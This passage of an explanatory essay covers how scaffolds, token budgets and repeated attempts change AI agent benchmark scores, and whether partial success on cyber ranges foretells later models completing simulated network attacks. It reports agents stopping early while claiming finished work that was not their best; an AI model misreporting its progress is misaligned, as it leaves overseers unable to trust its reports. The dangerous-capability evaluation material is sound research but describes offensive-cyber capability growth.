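Removing an obstacle produces a large gain only if the model can do the rest of the task. Liu and Han's minimal scaffold has no way to shorten a conversation, and with Qwen3.8-27B the conversation overflowed the context window in 11 of 45 hard tasks. The other two scaffolds almost never lost a run this way, but they still failed most of the same tasks.

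In the same study, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. In 34 runs the model's reply hit a length limit and OpenCode did not ask it to continue, and 33 of those runs failed. Counting all 34 as successes would have closed most of the gap. Liu and Han took 73 tasks on which an OpenCode run had ended at the limit and made two new attempts at each. Most of the attempts, 86 of 146, succeeded with the old limit still in place. With a higher limit, 99 did, an improvement that chance could still explain (p = 0.076).

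Tuning a model to one scaffold also affects its performance, at least in smaller models. *DCAS* (2026) tested four open models of about 30 billion parameters that their developers had fine-tuned on records of agents at work. Each did worse on at least one scaffold it had not been trained with. Before fine-tuning, the models' performance varied less between scaffolds. Liu and Han, citing this work, put the largest loss at 29 points.

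The leading companies' models show less sign of this. If Anthropic had tuned Opus 5.5 closely to Claude Code, the model should have done best there. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, however, it solved 36 or 37 with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's report on that model, credits varied training data for the model's good performance across scaffolds. Liu and Han's results partly agree, since the model's scores with the three scaffolds were within about 3 points of each other on the larger set, but on the hard tasks OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14.

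Newer CORE-Bench results make tuning a less convincing explanation for the jump with Opus 4.5. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected the test's faulty tasks, removed shortcuts and added new tasks. On the new version, Opus 4.5 scored 82 per cent with CORE-Agent and 90 per cent with Claude Code, a difference of three tasks out of 39. The old 36-point gap may therefore have been due in large part to the old tasks and grading, although the two newer runs also used different reasoning settings. Opus 4.6, the model's successor, solved all 39 tasks with CORE-Agent.

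GPT-5.4, however, scored 51 per cent with CORE-Agent and 95 per cent with Codex, so a leading model can still be badly matched to a serious scaffold. The failures were a poor guide to how much a different scaffold would help. GPT-5.4 accounted for 19 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures with the three models, and the most common cause was computing the wrong quantity. Anyone reading those transcripts would probably have concluded that the model had real limitations, but it failed only two tasks with Codex.

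The evidence is mixed on the common claim that weaker models gain more from a good scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changes results by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking, and describes the effect as larger for weaker models. Fan and colleagues found that a planning tool and ready-made tools for editing and searching files made weaker models more successful but added little to the accuracy of stronger ones. For the stronger models, planning mainly reduced costs, and those that were good with a command line could work more cheaply without the ready-made tools.

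Before running his tests for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. He tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The table shows the percentage-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds for the three Claude models, excluding runs disrupted by a software fault.

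| Model, weakest first | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |

The prediction held for the easier questions and failed for the harder ones. But the scaffold's structure probably accounts for less than the full 28-point gap. The simplest scaffold, with which Opus did worst, also had different web tools. The software fault mostly affected the two more complex scaffolds, and counting the disrupted runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the scaffolds may have supplied planning that the models would normally do themselves.

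A model may benefit most when it is strong enough to use a scaffold's tools but too weak to manage without them. That would explain why Opus gained little on easy questions, and why the weakest models in Google's hacking tests gained almost nothing from a much better scaffold. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, too, scaffolds written by GPT-5.6 Sol did not help two other models, Terra and Luna, play better. This is only a conjecture, but it fits the results better than a rule that weaker models always gain more.

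Averages can also hide large effects that cancel out. In Arjmandi's study, Opus 4.8 scored 9.0 points lower with Anthropic's scaffold than with deepagents on the 61 tasks from software projects, but 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest tasks. Weighted by number of tasks, these differences average to the overall −1.25. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the data, and there were few contest tasks, so the pattern needs a new test. It is unlikely to be chance, since randomly shuffling the "project" and "contest" labels produced a contrast this large only about 3 times in 1,000. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern.

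On single tasks, it is easier to mistake noise for a scaffold's special strengths. *ReCreate* (2026) reports that with one model, the best of several scaffolds solved 147 software problems, while at least one scaffold solved 184. The paper treats the other 37 as problems that a better scaffold could recover. But repeated runs of one scaffold would also solve some new problems each time, so some of the 37 come from having more attempts. Liu and Han checked whether such differences between scaffolds repeat, using two models on the hard tasks. In 12 cases, exactly one of two scaffolds solved the task in each of two runs. It was the same scaffold both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7, which is roughly what chance would produce. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model succeeded both times in 10 of 15 cases.

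A small average difference on software repair is weak evidence about how much scaffolds matter for other work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated an 84 per cent probability that results on individual tasks vary more between scaffolds than between models. It also measured how similarly models rank under different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-use test, a very uncertain estimate, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench.

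### Comparing scaffolds with larger training runs

A 5-point gain from a scaffold is hard to compare with a 5-point gain on another test, or with the benefit of a better model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect as the improvement.

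The gain from an improvement such as a scaffold is *C′/C*, where *C* is the computation used to train the model and *C′* is the estimated computation needed to train a model that matches the improved model's score without the improvement. If a scaffold raises a model's score from 40 to 50 per cent, and a model without the scaffold would need five times the training computation to score 50 per cent, the gain is 5.

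The same gain in points can be equivalent to different increases in training computation on different tests. Suppose that scores on one test rise by 25 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. A scaffold that adds 5 points is then equivalent to multiplying training computation by 10^(5/25), or about 1.6. On a test where scores rise by only 10 points for each tenfold increase, the same 5 points are equivalent to multiplying it by 10^(5/10), or about 3.2. A scaffold effect that looks small in points may therefore be equivalent to a large increase in training computation on a test where scores rise slowly as computation increases.

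Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running experiments, and often calculated only a minimum gain, measured in equivalent training computation. For example, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was over 20. They put the gain from an elaborate agent scaffold above 10 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. But they were comparing it with a simple prompt containing a few worked examples, and the scaffold cost about 80 times as much to run. Most of the improvements they studied had gains above 5.

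These figures don't mean that a scaffold is as useful as a model trained with 5 or 10 times the computation, because a larger training run usually improves a model at many things, while a calculator helps mostly with arithmetic. Multiplying the gains together could also overstate their combined effect, since two improvements may fix the same weakness. Developers now build several of the improvements on the 2023 list into their models during training, including step-by-step reasoning and tool use, so an evaluator can't expect to get the same gains by adding them again. Eli and Joel, who extended the analysis for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation, concluded that there wasn't enough existing data to forecast future gains and that experiments were needed.

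### Do current models have large unused capability?

ARC-AGI-3 provides a striking example for people who think the scaffold matters a lot. Lehmann and Vahdati report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 on the public games with a simple scaffold and 100 with scaffolds developed by people working with AI. Opus 5 also reached 100 with such scaffolds, but the ones it built for itself averaged about 40 on 20 of the same games. The developers of at least one of the scaffolds that scored 100 could use all the public games when choosing between versions, so some of its success might not carry over to new games. Still, this seems unlikely to account for a gap of about 60 points.

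Software may also be a poor place to look for unused capability, because companies earn a lot of money from programming agents and have worked hard on both the models and the scaffolds. They have probably put much less effort into agents that run a small business or operate ordinary desktop programs, where more of the failures might be easy to fix. Most of the controlled comparisons cover programming, and the one that covered general research questions, Starace's, found larger gaps.

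Others think that better models matter much more than scaffolds, and that developers' own training already elicits most of a model's capability. METR's 2024 experiment supports them, since OpenAI's post-training raised the score by 26 points (from 5 to 30 per cent, both rounded) and METR's scaffold work raised it by 8. Liu and Han's study also supports them. Its weakest model solved 10 to 15 of the 45 hard tasks, depending on the scaffold, and its strongest solved 36 to 38. Liu and Han also cite *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model and by 16.8 points across twelve models with one scaffold, though mostly in single runs. On ARC-AGI-3, where an earlier model had needed special engineering to do well, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 with a simple scaffold that preserved its reasoning between moves.

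These results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Switching between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent shows how much two existing scaffolds differ, but not how far both are from the best one anyone could build. Three scaffolds with equal scores could all be leaving the same ability unused. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that switching to another existing scaffold would gain little on programming tasks, provided the original has no obvious fault. They don't show how much a determined team could get from the same model, and on ARC-AGI-3 that turned out to be a great deal.

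## How many near-misses disappear with more attempts or a larger budget?

An evaluator can sometimes turn a failure into a success without changing the model or scaffold, by letting the agent work longer or try again. Whether a longer run helps depends largely on who ended the original one. A larger budget might be enough if the evaluator cut the agent off, but it won't help an agent that gave up with budget to spare unless something also makes the agent continue.

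### When the agent gives up

In *PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A language model graded each attempt against a long list of requirements, so agents earned credit for unfinished work. They had up to 12 hours per paper, but every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. To keep agents working, OpenAI then tested three of the models with a second scaffold, which removed the option to finish early and prompted the model to work in small pieces.

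| Model | Score when free to stop | Score when made to continue |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The second scaffold changed the prompts and also prevented agents from finishing early, so o1's gain may owe as much to the new prompts as to the extra time. The prompts are also the most likely reason Claude's score fell, since Claude seldom stopped early and removing that option should have made little difference to it. The researchers suspected that Claude would have beaten o1 if they had kept the original prompts and only prevented early finishes. Once o1 was using the new scaffold, more time did little for it. With 36 hours instead of 12 it scored 26.0 per cent, and on the four papers where the researchers followed its progress, its score mostly levelled off after the first hour.

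Newer agents still stop early. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed runs on two benchmarks that grade work as the agent submits it and keep the best result. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours, and the agent itself ended 66 per cent of runs, typically after a third of the budget. FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks with a 20-hour limit, and 77 per cent of runs ended before the limit, nearly always just after a graded submission.

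Agents tended to stop because they had submitted something, regardless of its quality. In 87 per cent of the AutoLab runs that the agent ended, it claimed that the work was complete, yet the last submission was the run's best only 26 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues compared runs that the agent ended with runs by the same model, on the same task, that had a similar score at that point but continued. The runs that continued gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE by the deadline. This comparison isn't an experiment, and the agents that continued may have had more ideas left to try. The researchers also used recorded runs to calculate the effect of having the scaffold start a fresh attempt whenever the agent quit, which was a gain of 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. Early stopping therefore hides some of current agents' ability, but only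 a modest amount on these tasks.

The same data suggest that the runs closest to success may not gain the most from extra time. After a long stretch without progress, a run was less likely to improve soon, but its next improvement was no smaller. Improvements tended to be larger the further a run had fallen behind other runs on the task. In one pair of stalled runs by the same model, the run with 65 points went on to gain 22.7, while the run with 91 gained 1.0.

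An agent can also leave a budget unused without formally giving up. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro in a simple loop of actions and results scored no higher than 30.7 per cent on a test of Chinese-language web research, even when its tool budget rose from 30 to 200 calls. It rarely opened a web page. With a scaffold that kept it informed of the remaining budget, its accuracy rose from 29.8 per cent with a budget of 3 calls to 37.4 with 200.

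Stopping a run early is sometimes better than continuing it. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a rule that ends a run as soon as the model predicts that it can no longer succeed. The rule saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens that models would have used on failed runs, and lowered their success rates by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Few runs recovered after the model had predicted failure, so continuing all of them would have used many more tokens for a small gain in success.

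### When the evaluator stops the run

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to give AI agents long runs on hacking tasks, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, and their scores soon levelled off. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, reports that this had changed by March 2026. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns, with software that condensed the earlier history to fit the model's context window. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

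AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. If going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds 5 points, going from 20 to 40 million adds another 5, and going from 40 to 80 million adds 5 more. The runs were fairly cheap, averaging about $10 and never reaching $60, but the costs add up because an evaluator needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

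AISI researchers then looked beyond security in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 the same simple scaffold and very large budgets on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts, the scaffold reported whether each submitted answer was right, and in the other five it only confirmed receipt. Agents could submit repeatedly, and one right answer counted as success even if the agent later replaced it. A run ended when the agent exhausted the budget, submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row, or learned that it had succeeded.

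The table compares scores at a typical published budget with those at the largest budget tested. The last column covers only runs with feedback and comes from the paper's figures on how runs ended.

| Benchmark | Typical budget → largest tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Unsolved runs that exhausted the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 8% |
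| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 14% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 39% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | under 1% |

The two large gains are averages over models that differed widely, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve tasks. A small budget does limit agents on the two software benchmarks, even though the gains there were small. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports an increase of about 25 per cent on those benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 to 10 million tokens. Evaluators commonly allow more than a million tokens on them, so their usual results already include most of that gain.

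The last column shows why a larger budget would probably fix few of the remaining failures, except on TerminalBench. Most unsolved runs ended with unused tokens because the agent kept returning to the same answer. Some of those agents might have found a new approach if the scaffold had let them continue, but they were no longer obviously searching for one.

HealthBench was the clearest case of extra computation not helping, since all six models levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks that computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and least when feedback is weak or absent. Agents gained almost 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, which looks like an exception, but part of that gain came from counting every guess. Resubmitting answers there raised success over the first answer by 25.2 points when agents received feedback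 and by 9.3 points when they did not. Even the 9.3-point rise includes credit for right answers that an agent might have gone on to abandon.

Results in security are also mixed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of offensive exercises, rose with spending. On BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks as defenders, more spending and more tool calls brought no meaningful improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on BOTS v1 and cost less than some lower-scoring models.

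### Why a fixed budget hides more in newer models

Newer models generally gain more from a large budget. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones mostly kept improving. On AISI's hacking exercises, the 80 per cent time horizon of the best recent models rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

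The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Among models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps a small budget for consistency will record slower progress than one with a large budget, even with the same models and tasks.

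A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. AISI studied 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking exercises. For each task, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, by any agent, and compared that token count with the time a skilled person needs. Token use grew as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person 60 times as long should take an agent about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than the fitted relation and are best treated as rough.

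The relation covers only tasks that some agent solved, so it can't show that more tokens alone would solve an unsolved task. But it is a reason not to infer much from a failure on a day-long task when the token budget would barely cover an hour-long one. AISI tested models on a simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours, and none completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### What ten attempts can do

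Evaluators can also spend a larger budget on separate attempts. They report the result as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent has the same chance p of success on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. But an agent that averages 10 per cent across a benchmark may not have a 10 per cent chance on every task.

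| Where the successes come from | Average success in one attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance on every task | 10% | 65% |
| A 20% chance on half the tasks, none on the others | 10% | 45% |
| Certain success on one task in ten, none on the others | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, another attempt never helps. The three agents look identical on a benchmark that runs each task once, so an evaluator has to run each task several times to find out which row is closest to the truth.

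Real agents usually fall between the extremes. The agent in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* had an average success rate of 68 per cent per attempt across 150 tasks. If it had had that chance on every task, it would have solved practically all of them within eight attempts. Instead, it failed all eight attempts on 28 tasks, so its pass@8 was 81 per cent.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones on the same total budget, so each short attempt got a tenth of the tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the long attempt succeeded 41.7 per cent of the time, and at least one of the ten short attempts succeeded 60.6 per cent of the time. On SWE-Bench Pro, the success rate rose only from 67.3 to 70.1 per cent, which suggests that the agents mostly failed the same tasks every time. Newer models benefited less from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4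 and Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one, presumably because each short attempt ended too soon.

### Someone has to recognise the success

A pass@10 score reflects what a user would get from ten attempts only if someone can pick out the right one. A programmer with a good set of tests can run all ten programs and keep the one that passes. A user who asks ten times for the average flow in the river example has no such test. Suppose the agent overlooks the frozen sensor in nine attempts and submits 41.97, but notices it once and submits 41.37. Pass@10 counts this as a success, but the user sees nine matching answers and one that looks like an error. A user who chose the most common answer would reliably get the wrong one.

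The size of this problem varies by task. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the no-feedback runs by the agent's first or last submission instead of its best, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept right answers once they had them. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. On the research and software tasks that Zheng and colleagues studied, keeping the last submission instead of the highest-graded one lowered scores by about 8 points.

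Success in any of several attempts is therefore a fair measure of usefulness when results are easy to check and failures do little harm. It works poorly for an agent that handles refunds, because each wrong attempt affects a customer before anyone can choose the best attempt.

### One success in ten

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten tries. Its reason, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, was that a model with a 10 per cent success rate "can likely be easily improved" to a much higher one. By this reasoning, a rare success suggests that a modest amount of further elicitation would make success reliable, whether or not anyone can recognise the right attempt.

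This is plausible when slips cause the nine failures, or when a developer can collect the successful runs and train the model on them. It is less plausible when the one success was a lucky guess. The rule is also noisy with only ten tries. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would fail it 35 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 1 per cent would pass it about 10 per cent of the time. Ruling out a 10 per cent success rate with 95 per cent confidence takes 29 straight failures.

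AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, agrees with Anthropic's reasoning and criticises both Anthropic and OpenAI for later allowing only one attempt on tests of AI research. It adds that users can often try several times or easily choose the best of several outputs.

The number of attempts can greatly affect a score. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on five tasks from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, such as making a training script run faster. AI Lab Watch reports that DeepMind first gave a score of about 0.15 and later recalculated it with multiple attempts as about 0.72. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the revised score as 0.73, where 1 corresponds to a good human-written solution, and says only that the recalculation used METR's methodology. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* defines its measure, score@k,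 as the best score in a sample of k runs.

The same model produced both scores, and both are accurate. The lower one, 0.15, describes a typical attempt, and the higher one, 0.73, describes the best of several. Someone who saw only the lower score would think the model much further from matching human experts than someone who saw only the higher one. The best-of-several score is reasonable on RE-Bench because most of the tasks let the agent measure its own result, so a user could easily find the best attempt. Much real research offers no such measure. The card still concludes that the model was far from matching human experts, citing average results of roughly 10 to 30 per cent of expert performance, although its best attempts sometimes matched or beat the reference solution.

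### Which failures a budget can fix

A larger budget should help an agent that was still making progress when the evaluator stopped it, but reaching the limit doesn't prove that the agent was still making progress. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn what a language model can do into a cheap, reusable tool. The evaluators' budget ended 21 of 60 runs. When the researchers removed the cut-off, some agents improved substantially, but most still fell short of the model's own performance for other reasons. An agent may also have solved the task before it reached the limit. In Arjmandi's comparison of scaffolds, 22 of the 81 runs that hit the time limit had already produced code that passed.

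A larger budget doesn't help an agent that is stuck and doesn't change its approach. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents with an information source that kept failing. Doubling the stated limit from 8 to 16 actions led the agents to answer at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and roughly doubled their calls to the broken source, but they succeeded no more often. Telling one small model that it could answer without evidence made it stop sooner, but it then often answered too early to get information from a source that was about to recover.

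A larger budget also doesn't help an agent that wrongly treats its task as finished. Both river agents would submit the same answers with ten times as many tokens. Separate attempts would help the first agent if it sometimes left out the unit, and the second if it sometimes detected the frozen sensor, though the user would still have to recognise the better answer. If the stored answer is wrong, neither more time nor more attempts will let an agent pass for the right reason.

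To measure how much the budget matters, an evaluator can run the agent once with a generous limit and calculate what the score would have been at lower limits. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends this because it compares the budgets on the same run. The method can exaggerate the benefit of a large budget if the agent knows its limit and paces itself. For example, an agent that answers at its sixteenth action will seem to fail with a budget of eight, even if it would have answered at its eighth action under that limit.

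AISI and Irregular also suggest plotting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It starts high, because short runs rarely succeed, and falls as the budget grows. It rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake or taken a hopeless approach. Beyond that point, a longer run may still solve a task for the first time, but starting again is usually cheaper for someone who only wants one success.

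## Does partial success show that the next model will succeed?

A larger budget improves the results of an existing model. The forecast is about future models, so testing it requires a record of how often past near misses were followed by success in the next model.

AISI has published results for two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing hacking ability. The agent has to carry out a long attack in which later stages depend on earlier ones. AISI counts the steps the agent completes, so even a failed run gets a score.

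### Two cyber ranges

The larger range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and has 32 steps. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps. The smaller range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. The newest models averaged between one and two steps, and no run completed more than three.

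Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones but could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint finished both.

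| Range | Best run by an earlier model | Mythos Preview, first version | Mythos Preview, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | 22 steps | 3 of 10 runs finished | 6 of 10 runs finished |
| Cooling Tower (7 steps) | 3 steps | No run finished | 3 of 10 runs finished |

Partial scores on The Last Ones gave warning that a model would complete it. They had climbed for a year and a half, and one run had got two thirds of the way, shortly before a model finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished it, in 3 of 10 runs, so the success did not depend on something unique to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics made a similar point about various other security tests, on which GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview.

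The warning was less precise than the step count suggests, though. AISI estimated that the 22 steps in the best early run represented about 6 of the 14 hours that an expert would need for the whole attack. The run had therefore completed 69 per cent of the steps but only 43 per cent of the work. (AISI later raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.)

The failed runs also did not show how much better the new model was. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over its ten runs, or about 220 in total. The three finished runs account for 96 of these, so the other seven averaged about 18. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 with the same budget of 100 million tokens. An evaluator who saw only the seven failures would have had little reason to think the new model could finish.

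On Cooling Tower, partial credit gave hardly any warning of later success, possibly because agents got stuck early. AISI explains that the first version of Mythos Preview stopped in the part of the range made up of ordinary IT systems, and cautions against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The early obstacle kept agents from reaching the remaining steps, which a model was able to complete once it got past that point.

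The "next model" may also be a later version of the current one. In this case, the first and later versions have the same name, and AISI concluded from the difference between them that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new release.

### A harder range, solved at once

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards disabled.

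GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth, and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The change from Sol to Astra surprised AISI. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range had taken five months to build and that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve it until the following year.

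The result is harder to interpret because a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. This made the range easier than planned, so the forecast of "next year" was for a somewhat harder test than the one the models passed. The range also had no human defenders. Sol's failures may overstate the gap, since Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt.

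Sol's results elsewhere gave mixed signals. Irregular tested Sol and GPT-6 Astra on shorter exercises, each about one kind of skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these average success rates:

| Type of exercise | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

With hindsight, the first two rows look like a warning that Sol had most of the parts and lacked only the ability to combine them. But the third row was also a partial success, and its score did not change. Someone who had taken each score below 100 as a sign of imminent success would have been right about the first two rows and wrong about the third, the skill that Sol was furthest from mastering.

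Low scores have been an equally unreliable sign of safety. AISI notes that the success rate on Irregular's hardest exercises rose from near zero to roughly 60 per cent. Success rates can rise this much in a fairly short time, so waiting for near-misses could leave little time to prepare.

### Why smooth progress can look sudden

Pass/fail scoring explains some of the suddenness. The chances of success at each step multiply over a long task, so steady improvement per step leaves the pass rate near zero for a long time and then raises it quickly. The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, allows a rough check. If every step has the same chance of success and the first failure ends the run, the average number of completed steps determines that chance. Raising it to the 32nd power gives the chance of finishing.

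| Agent and token budget | Average steps completed | Implied success rate per step | Implied chance of finishing | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 million | 1.7 | 63% | Practically zero | None |
| Opus 4.6, 10 million | 9.8 | 91% | 5% | None |
| Opus 4.6, 100 million | 16 | 95% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, 100 million | 22 | 98% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

The calculation is crude because real steps differ in difficulty, but its results are fairly close to what happened. At a 22 per cent chance of success, ten failures in a row would occur about 9 per cent of the time. Someone who made the calculation after testing Opus 4.6 would have expected a complete run fairly soon, even though Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o had the same pass/fail score.

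Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) made the general version of this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Other researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent in small language models and seemed to appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the abilities often seemed to emerge this way because of how researchers chose to measure them.

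"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first examines arithmetic by models in the GPT-3 family. Ability seemed to jump with model size when answers were scored as right or wrong, but it improved smoothly when they were scored by how many changes would make them right. Testing with many more questions showed that the smaller models had been getting some answers right, but too rarely for a small test to detect. The paper then examines reported cases of sudden improvement on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Over 92 per cent of them involved just two measures. One required an exact match with the stored answer, and the other gave full marks if the model rated the correct option as the most likely and nothing otherwise. Finally, the paper shows that ordinary image-recognition networks can also seem to acquire abilities suddenly when they are scored in a similarly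 strict way.

If a finer measure shows progress that doesn't appear in the pass rate, an evaluator can use near-misses to predict success. The objections to this argument matter just as much here.

Jason Wei, whose 2022 paper with colleagues popularised the idea of emergent abilities, replied that the strict measure is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of little use even though it is close. This doesn't refute Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of where the jumps came from, but it limits what that explanation implies for safety. An attack that succeeds only when every step works still goes from impossible to possible over a short period, even if the steps improve smoothly.

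A more serious objection is that some jumps remain even when performance is measured differently. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next piece of text. On some tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, and only then began to improve. This also happened with continuous measures. In such cases there is no partial progress before the threshold, so an evaluator who finds none has learned little about how the next model will perform.

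It can also be hard to find a finer measure that predicts whether a model will succeed. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability a model gives the right answer is not enough to predict whether it will choose that answer on a multiple-choice test. The choice also depends on the probability it gives each wrong answer, which changes less predictably as models grow. An agent may likewise take more right steps than its predecessor and still fail because a plausible wrong step has also become more likely.

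*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of agents that do research, argues that capability keeps improving whether or not abilities appear suddenly, a question on which it takes no side. The review also argues that researchers should retest every reported failure on each new model.

### How much help does the agent need?

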